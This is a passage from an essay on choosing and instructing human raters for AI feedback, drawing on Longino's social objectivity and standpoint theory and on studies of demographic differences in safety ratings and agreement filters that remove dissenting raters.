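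Eigi (2019), in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*, sets out and answers a related objection to Longino from the philosopher Anna Leuschner. An objective community has to include all the relevant perspectives. It needs objective standards to identify them, but on Longino's account only an objective community can produce those standards. In practice, the existing members' standards may keep newcomers out. Leuschner would therefore settle who belongs by political decision, case by case.

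Eigi replies that people can share standards without sharing a fixed set of beliefs. On this reading, which draws on the philosopher Isabelle Peschard, members must share accountability, which means that each treats the others' claims and criticisms as something she has to answer. Eigi's example is the 2005 Arctic Climate Impact Assessment. Indigenous people reviewed and helped write parts of the report, and chose how involved to be in each chapter. They knew a great deal about snow, ice and seasonal weather, and didn't have to master the norms of climate science before anyone would listen. Eigi adds that a political decision to include laypeople may not be enough, because experts can invite them and then ignore them.

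This removes the circle, but accountability doesn't determine which label a rater should choose. A rater pool needs standards in both senses. It needs specific rules so that people label a batch consistently, and the people who write those rules must answer raters who say a rule is wrong. The slur rule would do less damage if its authors had to defend it, and perhaps revise it, when members of the smaller group objected.

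Longino's condition also requires the standards to be public, so rules that every rater knows but no user can read meet it only in part. Many standards aren't public. Röttger and colleagues note that 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators became public through a whistleblower in 2021. Lambert observes that nobody outside the companies can measure whether models behave as the raters' instructions specified, because the companies keep their work on human feedback closed.

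### How guidelines shape the labels

Small choices in a guideline can change the labels, and therefore the model trained on them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five versions of a task in which raters in the United States labelled hate speech and offensive language in English tweets, and found that the choice of version affected the models trained on the labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing in different words, yet the average rating shifted by 17.7 points. The shift was statistically significant for only one pair, so the study is better evidence that wording can matter than of how much it usually does.

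Examples in the instructions pass their authors' habits on to the people who read them. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examines language datasets that crowdworkers wrote after reading sample items. The workers reproduced patterns from the samples, and in five datasets they used the most common pattern even more often than it appeared in the samples. When researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing any samples, the pattern became much less frequent, so the task itself wasn't the only cause. These workers were writing items, not rating them, but raters could be influenced in the same way by a guideline that illustrates "offensive" with three similar insults.

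Designers can also steer raters on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers had people compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, and tried to get them to judge either by the points a route collected or by how far its moves fell short of the best available ones. Training people in one of these standards moved their choices towards it, as did replacing the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" with one written to encourage that standard. But when the researchers trained people to count points, the reward functions learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly, so a developer can choose the wrong standard even if raters apply it faithfully.

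These issues remain when an AI model does the rating. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how the task was structured, how many items the model labelled at once, whether it had to report its confidence, and which model did the labelling. Labels can be reliable under one design and still change under another, so the paper treats the design as part of the measuring instrument.

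### Shared standards still need interpreting

More detailed guidelines reduce the room for judgement but can't remove it. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a general principle rarely determines how it should be applied. Someone who has to avoid harm and be helpful must still decide which features of a case matter, how broadly to read each principle, and which one takes priority when they conflict. Each preference label therefore involves a small act of interpretation that the label doesn't record.

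Razeghi relies on measurements by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They had the AI model GPT-4o judge pairs of replies from two public datasets of human preferences about safety, deciding which reply better fitted each of 21 principles. In some pairs, no principle favoured either reply. In about 15–20% of pairs, principles conflicted. For example, "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" does more to refer the user to an expert. When at least one principle favoured a reply and none opposed it, human raters still chose the other reply 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data on harmlessness and 14.4% of the time in the other dataset.

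Buyl and colleagues call these contrary labels arbitrary, which is too strong. The raters had never worked from those 21 principles, which the researchers borrowed from another project. GPT-4o's reading of a principle such as "reject cruelty" is also an interpretation, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. A rater who disagreed with that reading may have been careless, or may have noticed something the list leaves out. The figures do support Razeghi's more modest claim that nobody could have derived the labels from the principles alone.

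Interpretation can also be biased in a consistent direction. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, accept Longino's general approach but argue that a community can share public standards and still apply them unfairly. They cite an experiment in which people chose a manager for a construction company, a job that needed both education and experience. When the man had more education and the woman more experience, participants preferred the man. When the researchers swapped the genders, only a minority chose the more educated candidate, who was now the woman. Most participants justified their choice by a legitimate criterion, but they tended to stress whichever criterion favored the man.

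Lee and Schunn also examined 423 reviews of papers submitted to a cognitive science conference. Inflammatory remarks appeared in 13% of the reviews of philosophy papers and 7% of the reviews of psychology papers. They interpret this difference as a sign that a discipline's culture affects how its members apply shared standards. This is weaker evidence than the hiring experiment, because the philosophy and psychology papers may have differed. They also cite earlier research in which reviewers agreed on the criteria for good work but often disagreed about whether a given manuscript met them.

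A rubric with fixed weights would have stopped the participants from shifting between education and experience, but a rater could still apply a criterion such as "respectful" more strictly to some people than to others. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they applied to each item, since most projects lose this information. A single record wouldn't reveal bias, because education is a good reason to hire somebody, so a developer would have to compare many decisions to see the pattern.

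### When there is a right answer

Coyne comes close to the view that all this concerns only interpretation and values, and that disagreement over facts is simply error. For factual questions, Coyne treats agreement between raters as a reasonable check and a single majority label as often defensible, following the Condorcet jury theorem. If five raters judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time.

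Fazelpour and Fleisher see factual disagreement as more than error. They argue that it is most useful when a task is complex, uncertain or dependent on local knowledge. Many factual tasks are all three, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Whether a model can give real help with a biological attack is a factual question, but answering it takes technical knowledge, an idea of what attackers are capable of, and experience of getting round a model's safeguards. One tester is unlikely to have all of these. If one tester finds a method that works, nine others who found none are wrong if they conclude that the model can't help.

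Coyne's position and theirs conflict less than they seem, because the jury theorem assumes independent judgments. If all five raters learned the dose from the same outdated chart, they will be right or wrong together, and the majority will be no more reliable than any one of them. A lone dissenter who used a different source is then more useful than a fifth identical vote. Disagreement about a word count, on the other hand, needs only a recount. Developers should therefore check the answer instead of taking a vote when checking is easy. When it is difficult, they can use disagreements to decide where to look first.

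### Signs of a badly posed question

Raters can agree closely even when the question they are asked is a bad one. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to get their coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. They had applied the definitions consistently, but the definitions no longer matched what most viewers mean by violence. When people who know the subject find a confidently assigned label absurd, the developer should check whether the question is at fault before blaming the raters.

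Agreement among raters can also depend on how the question is worded. A developer can test for this in a pilot by writing two versions of the question that it believes are equivalent and giving each to a random half of the raters. It should compare the labels as well as the agreement scores. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, nearly everyone in one half marks the same 30 as offensive, and nearly everyone in the other half marks the same 50. Alpha is high in both halves, so a developer that used only one version would not notice that at least 20 labels depend on the wording. A difference in the labels is a warning only if the designer thought the two versions were equivalent. Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, changed their question because they wanted a different kind of answer.

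Raters sometimes agree about every component of a question but disagree about the overall answer. If they all accept that the painkiller reply is slightly risky and fairly useful, but half call it harmful, the question contains a value judgement that nobody has stated. Raters who keep asking whose standard to use have noticed a similar omission.

Kraus and Kroll advise developers to ask whether disagreements in a pilot come from a flaw in the task, an ambiguity in the instructions or a real need for personal judgement. If a clearer instruction resolves the disagreement without deciding the contested point, the instructions were ambiguous. If raters still disagree, they disagree about the matter itself, and a developer that keeps adding definitions until they agree will repeat the television researchers' mistake.

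## Choosing who gives the feedback

A pilot reveals only disagreements among the people who take part in it. If the developer in the joke case had tested its question only on the larger group, it would have seen a lopsided split and could easily have attributed the split to taste.

Developers usually describe a varied pool as a mix of ages, genders, ethnic groups and countries. But raters also differ in their values, training, and how much they have thought about their own position in society. These differences don't always follow demographic lines. Two women of the same age and ethnicity can disagree about most jokes, and a demographically balanced pool can consist entirely of people who think teasing is harmless. So developers have to decide which differences they need before setting quotas.

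### Values, social position and standpoint

For Longino, the differences that matter are differences in values and background assumptions. Social position matters only so far as it leads people to assume different things, which it often does. Bueter (2024) points out in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that science long excluded women while producing theories about why they were unsuited to it. The exclusion kept out critics who might have questioned those theories.

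Standpoint theorists give social position a larger role. Feminist thinkers began to develop the theory in the 1970s by adapting Marxist arguments about what workers can see of a class society. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, argues that ordinary scientific method is too weak to find values that an entire research community shares, so whether anyone challenges them depends on luck. She wants researchers to look for these values by starting their questions from the lives of marginalised people.

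One of her examples comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Where women do most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, men in ruling groups are free to do abstract work. The better the women do the caring, the less those men notice that it is work. Someone who starts from the carer's day will ask who does this work and why. A rater pool could miss similar things. If a model drafts a timetable that leaves every evening free for study, raters who have never looked after a child may find it realistic, while a carer would ask who is cooking. Harding thinks anyone can learn to start from such questions, though doing so doesn't guarantee an objective answer.

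Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, discusses the three claims that make up standpoint theory. First, knowledge is situated, meaning that people's place in a hierarchy of power, the work they do and the concepts available to them shape and limit what they know. Second, a standpoint is an achievement that people reach through critical reflection, not something they have simply by belonging to a group. Third, people with little power can have an epistemic advantage, meaning that they may know some things better than the powerful do. Wylie says this advantage depends on the question, and nobody can assume in advance that gender, for example, will be what matters. She says that all sides now reject the ideas that social groups have a fixed essence and that oppressed people automatically know better.

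By 2010 it was unclear whether standpoint theory still differed from the feminist empiricism of Longino and others, because each had adopted ideas from the other. Intemann (2010), in *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory*, identifies two remaining disagreements, about which kind of diversity benefits a scientific community and what role ethical and political values can play. Empiricists want a range of values so that people with opposing values keep one another in check, which seems to require including people with sexist values. Standpoint theorists instead want people from a range of social positions, and they can treat some political values as good reasons in their own right. Intemann favors merging the two views.

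Bueter also wants both kinds of diversity, but she values them because they lead people to find biases and blind spots. She agrees with standpoint theorists that some perspectives are more useful than others, because those historically excluded from science are the most likely to challenge its assumptions.

A developer can learn something from each side. A rater who sees nothing wrong with demeaning jokes may still expose a weak argument in the guidelines. That is a reason to hear her, but not by itself a reason to count her preference in the reward model. The idea that a standpoint has to be achieved is harder for developers to act on, because a demographic quota recruits people by social position, and working alone on a rating platform does nothing to turn that position into a standpoint. Some raters will already have a standpoint, perhaps through a union or a patients' group, so a developer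 that wants standpoints might do better to recruit through such organisations.

### Representation as a democratic claim

All these arguments are about getting better judgements. There is also a democratic argument for a representative pool, which is that people who have to live with a decision have a claim to a say in it, however well they judge. Residents can claim a vote on a new road even if engineers would choose the same route or a better one.

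The two kinds of argument support different pools. For a democratic purpose, a group that makes up 10% of the affected population should have about 10% of the influence, and random selection is a fair way to fill the places. For finding mistakes, a 10% share of the raters may be far too small. If five randomly chosen raters judge each reply, about 59% of replies will have no rater from that group. A developer that wants the group's criticism should make its share of the pool larger than its share of the population. The developer can still weight the votes afterwards so that each group's influence matches its share of the population.

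Representation also depends on choosing the right population. A pool that matches the US population doesn't represent a product's users in Nigeria. Even a representative pool has no say if the developer collects its judgments and then overrules them.

If research showed that demographic groups never differ in their ratings, quotas would be much less useful for finding mistakes, but the democratic claim would be unaffected.

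### How much groups differ on average

Research on this question needs many ratings of each item and information about the raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, set out to provide both because work on AI safety had largely neglected how populations differ in what they consider unsafe. One part of DICES contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. *SimBench* (2025), which reuses this part, describes 173 raters balanced by gender and between the United States and India. They judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, and each question has about 72 answers. In a smaller part, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report low agreement in this smaller part, with a Krippendorff's alpha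 of 0.24.

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) introduced POPQUORN, a set of 45,000 responses from 1,484 people whose sex, age and race matched the US population. Some rated online comments for offensiveness or emails for politeness, while others rewrote emails or answered questions about a passage. On the five-point offensiveness scale, Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them about 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did. Men's and women's scores didn't differ significantly.

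Scores on the reading questions also varied with race, age and education, even though those questions have right answers. Pei and Jurgens note that this pattern mirrors known inequalities in education and economic opportunity. A gap between groups therefore does not always reflect a difference in perspective.

They also compared each racial group's average ratings with the scores in the dataset the comments came from. The correlation was 0.66 for White raters and about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters, and they infer that the original raters were probably White. This inference is shaky because a sample that mirrors the United States contains many more White raters, so their averages are less noisy and would correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

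*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) describes DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images. The researchers combined two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups into 30 groups and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After excluding raters who did badly on attention checks, they had 637 people and 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs of a prompt and an image. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. It was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest age group compared with the oldest. When raters were asked how harmful *other people* would find the image, the probability for Black compared with White raters fell to 0.53. The researchers chose images that had divided earlier raters, so the gaps may be smaller on ordinary images.

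Yet small average gaps between groups can change the verdict on some items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety test by repeatedly drawing five responses from one group and five from everybody else, then averaging each set. Of the 450 pairs concerning bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the rest of the pool passed as safe.

### Strict raters and strict groups

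A gap between two groups' averages may come from a few unusual people. Pei and Jurgens allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some raters being stricter than others. Each of their 262 offensiveness raters judged about 50 comments, so one strict person contributes about 50 high scores. Suppose a group has 30 raters, single ratings typically vary by 1 point, and raters' personal averages vary by 0.6. If an analyst treats the group's 1,500 ratings as separate opinions, the standard error of its average is about 0.03 points. Allowing for differences in strictness raises it to about 0.11, and many apparent gaps could then be due to chance in who was recruited.

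Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the POPQUORN offensiveness ratings, allowing for how strict each rater was. No demographic characteristic had a clear effect on its own, either in these ratings or in a separate hate speech dataset. Their method shrinks small, uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't show that the groups rate alike.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) also allowed for strictness in its analysis of eight safety datasets, including DICES and DIVE. Demographic characteristics improved the statistical fit in six datasets and accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters on average across all eight. The two analyses are compatible, because Saakyan and colleagues tested the characteristics together, whereas Maurer and colleagues tested whether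 each one stood out among hundreds or thousands of possible effects. Group differences probably exist in much of this data, but they are small compared with the differences between individuals.

### From groups to individuals

Inferring what one person will do from her group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose that two groups of 1,000 raters judge the same reply, and that 55% of the first group and 45% of the second call it offensive. If the groups really agreed, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 trials. But guessing a rater's answer from her group would be right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Group membership accounts for 1% of the variance in the answers.

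Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain such results by splitting each rating into three parts:

rating = baseline for the item + shift for the rater's demographic profile + individual remainder

The baseline is how a broad pool would rate the item. The shift is the typical effect of a given profile on that item's rating, and the remainder is everything else about the rater. If an analyst averages the ratings of n people with the same profile, the shift stays the same, but the variance of the remainder falls to 1/n of what it was. In the example, knowing the group reduces squared prediction error by 1% for a single rater and by about half for an average of 100 raters from one group.

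In the three datasets they studied, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same item. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) similarly attribute about 8% of the variance in people's labels of sexist tweets to demographics, and find that the content of the tweet matters far more. In the joke case, group membership accounts for about 22% of the variance in votes, so the hypothetical groups differ much more than real groups usually do.

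### Why the prediction studies seem to conflict

Several teams have trained models to predict individual raters' labels, and have reached opposite conclusions about whether demographics help. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the United States in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. Their baseline model learned from each rater's own labels. They then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and built control versions that assigned raters to groups at random. Models with the real groups did no better than those with random groups, and neither significantly improved on the baseline.

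So a rater's group adds little when a model has already learned how she rates. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps with raters the model has never seen, using 147,297 ratings from five collections, including parts of DICES and POPQUORN. When the model predicted how raters from its training data would rate new texts, their age, gender, race and education helped, but an ID number alone helped much more. For new raters, the four attributes added almost nothing. Most of the earlier gain had come from raters with a unique combination of attributes, which the model could use to identify them individually.

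*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) disagrees. Its model combined many more attributes, including political ideology, and predicted individual hate speech labels with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.725, compared with 0.415 for a model that saw only the text. But the data were split by text, so almost every rater in the hate speech test had also appeared in training, and the model could again have used detailed profiles to recognize individual raters. The size of the gain also depends on the software that encodes the text. With another encoder, the text-only model scored 0.698 and the model with rater attributes scored 0.708. The paper's toxicity results are somewhat better evidence, because about a third of the test raters were new and a modest gain remained with every encoder.

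How much demographics matter also depends on the task. Xu and colleagues found that demographics were only weakly related to ratings of chatbot safety, but strongly related to ratings of conversations between doctors and patients. Their model, which uses different sub-networks for different demographic groups, did better on the data with stronger demographic patterns.

Wang and colleagues gave language models the raters' profiles and found little consistent improvement in predicting individual ratings, but clearer gains in predicting the averages of groups and of the whole pool. For the pool average, the best method reduced the mean squared error of prompted models from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of this gain may come just from averaging varied answers. Without profiles, a model tends to give the same yes-or-no answer for every rater, whereas varied profiles produce varied answers that average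 to a graded score.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the questions are separated:

| Question | Answer so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do groups' average ratings differ? | Often, by a little | Pei and Jurgens; Rastogi and colleagues |
| Do they differ after allowing for strict and lenient raters? | In many safety datasets, but not clearly in every dataset | Saakyan and colleagues; Maurer and colleagues |
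| Does a person's group help predict her ratings if her past ratings are known? | Hardly | Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) |
| Does it help with a person the model has never seen? | Very little in most tests | Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) |
| Does it help predict a group's average? | Yes | Wang and colleagues |

None of these studies tests standpoint theory's claim that a standpoint must be achieved, because asking people their gender or ethnicity identifies their social position but not what they have come to understand from it.

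### Combinations and countries

Studying one rater characteristic at a time can hide differences that appear when researchers combine characteristics. In the hate speech data that Maurer and colleagues analysed, older conservatives tended to give lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. In an analysis of age alone, these two patterns would partly cancel out.

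Rastogi and colleagues measured a group's cohesion by dividing its members' agreement with one another by their agreement with outsiders. A result of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The youngest age group scored 1.04 and Black raters as a whole 1.12, but young Black raters scored 1.39. Combinations of age and gender showed no such effect, so a developer can't assume that every intersection matters. Agreement across the whole pool was only 0.24, so the members of even a cohesive group may disagree a great deal.

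A rater's country also matters in some datasets, though most can't be used to test this. All the raters in both studies by Orlikowski and colleagues were in the United States. Saakyan and colleagues screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones, using an international survey that places societies on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's zone helped predict her ratings even after they accounted for demographics. Zone didn't improve the predictions in DIVE, whose raters all lived in the United Kingdom or the United States.

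Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that roughly 10% of items are culturally sensitive. They divided countries into four quadrants, by whether each country is high or low on each scale, and looked for items that people in probably only one quadrant would consider unsafe. One such item was a comment that begins "Disgusting!" and attacks the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries marked it as harmful, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did.

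The 10% figure is probably too high, because the rule also picks up random variation. It accepts quadrants with as few as three raters. If two quadrants have three raters each, and every rater is equally likely to answer "safe" or "unsafe" regardless of culture, the rule will flag about 22% of items. Most real items are less evenly balanced and many have more raters, so chance can't explain all the flagged items. But a stricter threshold lowers the share to around 3%, and Saakyan and colleagues call their results a rough estimate.

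### A way to select raters

Although demographics predict individual ratings poorly, they can still be useful in recruitment, where a developer wants somebody in the pool to notice what the others miss. Suppose that 5% of one group and 15% of another would object to a certain reply. Any given member of either group probably won't object, and if the groups are the same size, membership explains less than 3% of the variance in who does. Yet the chance that at least one of ten raters objects is 40% if they come from the first group and 80% if they come from the second.

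Recruiting people who hold the relevant assumption would work even better. If half of them would object, a random group of four has a 94% chance of including at least one objector. Demographics are a substitute when the developer doesn't know which assumption is relevant.

So the developer should start with the items. It can take replies from a pilot and ask what a person would have to believe to judge them one way or the other. In the joke case, someone who prefers the joke may believe that teasing a stranger is friendly, that nobody identifies with the joke's target, or that a laugh is worth a little offence. The developer's staff can't list the assumptions they all share, which is Harding's complaint about scientific method. They should therefore also ask people outside the company, starting with the people such jokes usually target, and keep some places in the pool for people recruited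 without a theory of what they will notice.

The developer then needs a way to find people who differ on each assumption, often a short screening question about experience or values. Maurer and colleagues found that raters' concern for protecting vulnerable people was related to their ratings in D3CODE, a dataset of comments rated by more than 4,000 people from several world regions. They split the raters randomly into two halves and found the relationship in both.

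Some attitude questions are too close to the rating to be used for screening raters. In another dataset, the clearest predictors of a toxicity rating were whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether she thought the site should remove it. A developer that screened people with questions like these would be choosing raters for the ratings they were likely to give.

The developer should recruit several people for each view, from different social positions where possible, because no single person can speak for a group. Even a carefully balanced pool is only one of many the developer could have drawn, and another might give different results. Only about half of the effects that Maurer and colleagues found in D3CODE appeared in both halves of the raters, although the halves had almost the same make-up.

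Setting quotas for combinations of characteristics quickly becomes expensive. DIVE used 637 raters to fill its 30 groups. Dividing each group by the four cultural quadrants would make 120 groups and require about 2,550 raters. Saakyan and colleagues recommend quotas for quadrant as well as for age, gender and ethnicity, but a developer on a smaller budget should combine only the characteristics it has reason to think interact on its task. If a developer can't ask raters about culture directly, Saakyan and colleagues suggest using the country where each rater has lived longest or was born, since a recent migrant may not yet have absorbed the values of her new country.

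The developer must also match items to suitable raters. Random assignment can easily send a slur against women to a handful of men. Maurer and colleagues advise having many women of different backgrounds rate such items, while uncontroversial items may need less care. Saakyan and colleagues trained models to identify culturally sensitive items so that developers could spend their budget on those. The better model had an F1 score of 0.72 on a test where flagging every item would score about 0.67, so developers still need to look at the items themselves.

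After recruitment, the developer can use demographics to compare the pool with the people its model affects, and to compare groups' ratings after adjusting for how strict or lenient each rater is. If a group's ratings stand out, the developer should find out why. The group may have made a different assumption, found an instruction confusing or happened to receive different items. Maurer and colleagues found that one apparent effect of religion arose because Hindu raters happened to receive more of the comments with slang and misspellings. The developer should publish the results only in broad categories, because a combination of attributes that lets a model single out one rater can also reveal who that person is.

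The make-up of the pool matters in itself for the democratic claim, and screening for assumptions cannot replace it. When the aim is to find mistakes, a lopsided pool is a warning sign that the screening missed something. If the developer in the joke case screened people for their attitudes to humour and ended up with almost nobody from the smaller group, its screening questions probably missed the assumption on which the two groups differ.

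## Leaving raters out, weighing expertise and using AI raters

Developers also screen people out on purpose. Suppose an applicant to the pool in the joke case prefers the joke because she despises the people it mocks. She holds an assumption that few other raters share, and this seems to count in her favour under Longino's theory. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino wrote that a community must actively cultivate potential dissenters as well as refrain from discounting them.

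### The problem of pernicious diversity

Hicks (2011), in *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?*, set out the objection that if every set of values needs opponents to expose its biases, a community with many feminists would have to cultivate misogynists and, in the most extreme version, Nazi scientists. Hicks (2023) traces this objection, now called the problem of pernicious diversity, to Natalia Baeza, who raised it in a graduate seminar in about 2007.

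The most common reply appeals to Longino's requirement of uptake, which expects critics, as well as the community they criticise, to take account of the answers they receive. A race scientist who keeps repeating a refuted claim breaks this rule, so other scientists may stop listening. A developer applying the rule to a rater pool would admit applicants whatever their values and remove someone only after she had repeatedly ignored the answers to her objections. But most raters never receive an answer, so the developer would first have to give them a way to object and get a response. The rule also wouldn't exclude a bigot who responds politely to every point.

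In *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, forthcoming in the *Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal*, Hicks finds two further faults with the reply. Deciding whether a whole line of research has failed to respond to criticism takes time and specialist knowledge, and its supporters can dispute the result. Researchers who attribute racial inequality to genes already say that their opponents are the ones who won't listen. Hicks also thinks the reply gives the wrong reason, because racist science is objectionable mainly because it harms people, and would remain so even if the researchers were open-minded.

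Borgerson (2009), in *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, would have the theory put even more emphasis on cultivating strong dissent. Outsiders could join a debate if they shared at least one of the community's standards, and anyone presenting an idea would have to disclose competing interests. According to Hicks, Borgerson has since accepted that such a theory lets bigots express their views and have them considered. Borgerson's concession is smaller than it seems, because a community can consider a view without recruiting people who hold it.

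A different reply relies on tempered equality. Rolin (2021), in *Tensions Among Ideals*, repeats her 2017 argument that this condition doesn't protect speech that undermines it. Racist and sexist ideologies deny people a hearing because of who they are, so a community committed to equal standing can refuse to accommodate those ideologies. A developer who followed Rolin would look at how raters treat other people's judgements. A rater can find the joke funny without breaking the condition, but breaks it by writing that complaints from the smaller group don't matter because "those people" are always offended.

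How much this reply excludes depends on what equality means. Hicks distinguishes formal equality, which gives everyone the same formal standing, from relational equality, which aims to replace social hierarchies. A racist applicant has the same right to join as anyone else under formal equality, but not under relational equality, because her views support a hierarchy. Hicks finds some basis for both readings in Longino. The 1990 version of the condition was meant to stop a group from dominating through political power, while the 2002 version stresses differences in intellectual capacity.

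A developer might instead ask all raters to accept the principles behind the pool's rules, such as equal standing and room for reasonable disagreement. Hicks considered a similar requirement of good faith in 2011 and judged it just as objectionable, on feminist grounds, as the original problem. The requirement would also screen raters badly, because a bigot could sign a pledge without meaning it. Someone whose religious tradition rejects liberal pluralism might honestly refuse to sign, even though she despises nobody and would notice things that other raters miss.

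### Odious values as a reason in themselves

Hicks's own answer is that "the problem with Nazis is that they are Nazis." She considers odious moral views sufficient reason to marginalise someone, whether or not that person also reasons badly. She proposes doing this, without necessarily imposing a ban, by raising the burden of proof for funding, publishing or honouring a line of research in proportion to the harm it can be expected to cause. A 2023 report on behavioural genetics, whose authors included supporters and critics of the field, came close to this. They agreed that nobody should fund or publish comparisons of racial or ethnic groups on socially sensitive traits without a compelling justification, though they disagreed about what would count as one.

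For raters, a higher burden of proof could mean that the developer ignores a preference based on contempt unless there is an independent reason for it. Clough and Loges argue in *Racist Value Judgments as Objectively False Beliefs* that racist value judgements express empirically false beliefs. If they are right, a developer could also discount some of these ratings as factual errors. This wouldn't cover every case, since a rater could have accurate beliefs about a group and still not care whether a joke humiliates its members.

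The problem is easier to handle in a rater pool than in science, because a developer can hear someone's criticism without counting her ratings. If the hostile applicant points out that the guidelines protect one religion from mockery but not another, the developer can check whether she is right. It can take her objection in writing, so that nobody from the group she despises has to argue with her. Longino's demand for dissent concerns criticism, so it doesn't require the developer to let the applicant's preference raise the joke's score. The democratic argument for representation is harder to satisfy this way, because the model affects her too.

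Excluding people for their values becomes a problem when the screening also removes people whose views are merely unpopular. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, of whom 20 hold an odious view and 100 hold an unpopular but harmless one, such as that comedians should never joke about religion. A screening question excludes 90% of the first group but, because of how it is worded, also excludes 20% of the second. It removes 18 people with the odious view and 20 with the harmless one, so most of those it excludes are people the pool might need.

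Hicks mostly sets aside the question of who decides which values are odious, saying only that no one group has a clearly privileged position in ethical inquiry. In a rater pool, the developer does have a privileged position, because it writes the screening question and pays the people who pass. Hicks recommends that anyone who relies on controversial values admit they are controversial and argue for them. A developer could do this by publishing its reasons for excluding people, basing those reasons on what raters write or do wherever possible, and letting outsiders review a sample of its rejections.

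### Filters that remove people for disagreeing

Developers also exclude raters without asking about their values. The agreement filters that Munir and colleagues describe are meant to catch spammers, people who answer without doing the task.

Suppose the pool in the joke case has 100 raters who all judge the same 100 pairs of replies. The two groups don't differ on 70 of the pairs, and everyone matches the majority on 90% of these. The other 30 pairs contain jokes like the original one. Members of the larger group match the majority on 80% of these, and members of the smaller group on 10%. Overall, a typical member of the larger group matches the majority on 87 pairs, and a typical member of the smaller group on 66.

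If the developer drops everyone who scores below 75, it will lose almost the entire smaller group and hardly anyone else. The neutral reply's share of the vote in the original comparison then falls from 27% to 20%. Agreement among the remaining raters rises, so the data look better. Even if the developer dropped only the five lowest scorers, all five would probably come from the smaller group, which would lose half its members.

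In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on real raters. They needed datasets that kept the spammers' answers and identified the spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered qualified. One was the smaller part of DICES, in which 19 of the 123 raters had failed earlier quality checks. The other was an opinion survey of 207 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of whom were spammers. One filter scores raters by their average agreement with the others. A second, MACE, estimates how often each rater gives the true answer, and a third, CrowdTruth, makes allowances for ambiguous items.

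In DICES, 85% of the raters were genuine, so keeping everyone would classify 85% of them correctly. The agreement filter and MACE did slightly better than this, but were most accurate when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of raters. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than keeping everyone. When the filters removed more than about 5% of raters, the average labels moved away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of answers the most.

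The filters fail partly because they rest on the mistaken assumption that spammers stand out by answering randomly. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out were less random than genuine raters because they gave nearly the same answer every time. If most replies in a batch are safe, someone who clicks "safe" without reading will usually agree with the majority, so an agreement filter will keep her and may drop a careful dissenter. The 5% figure is a rough guide because it comes from only two datasets and the spammer labels could be wrong.

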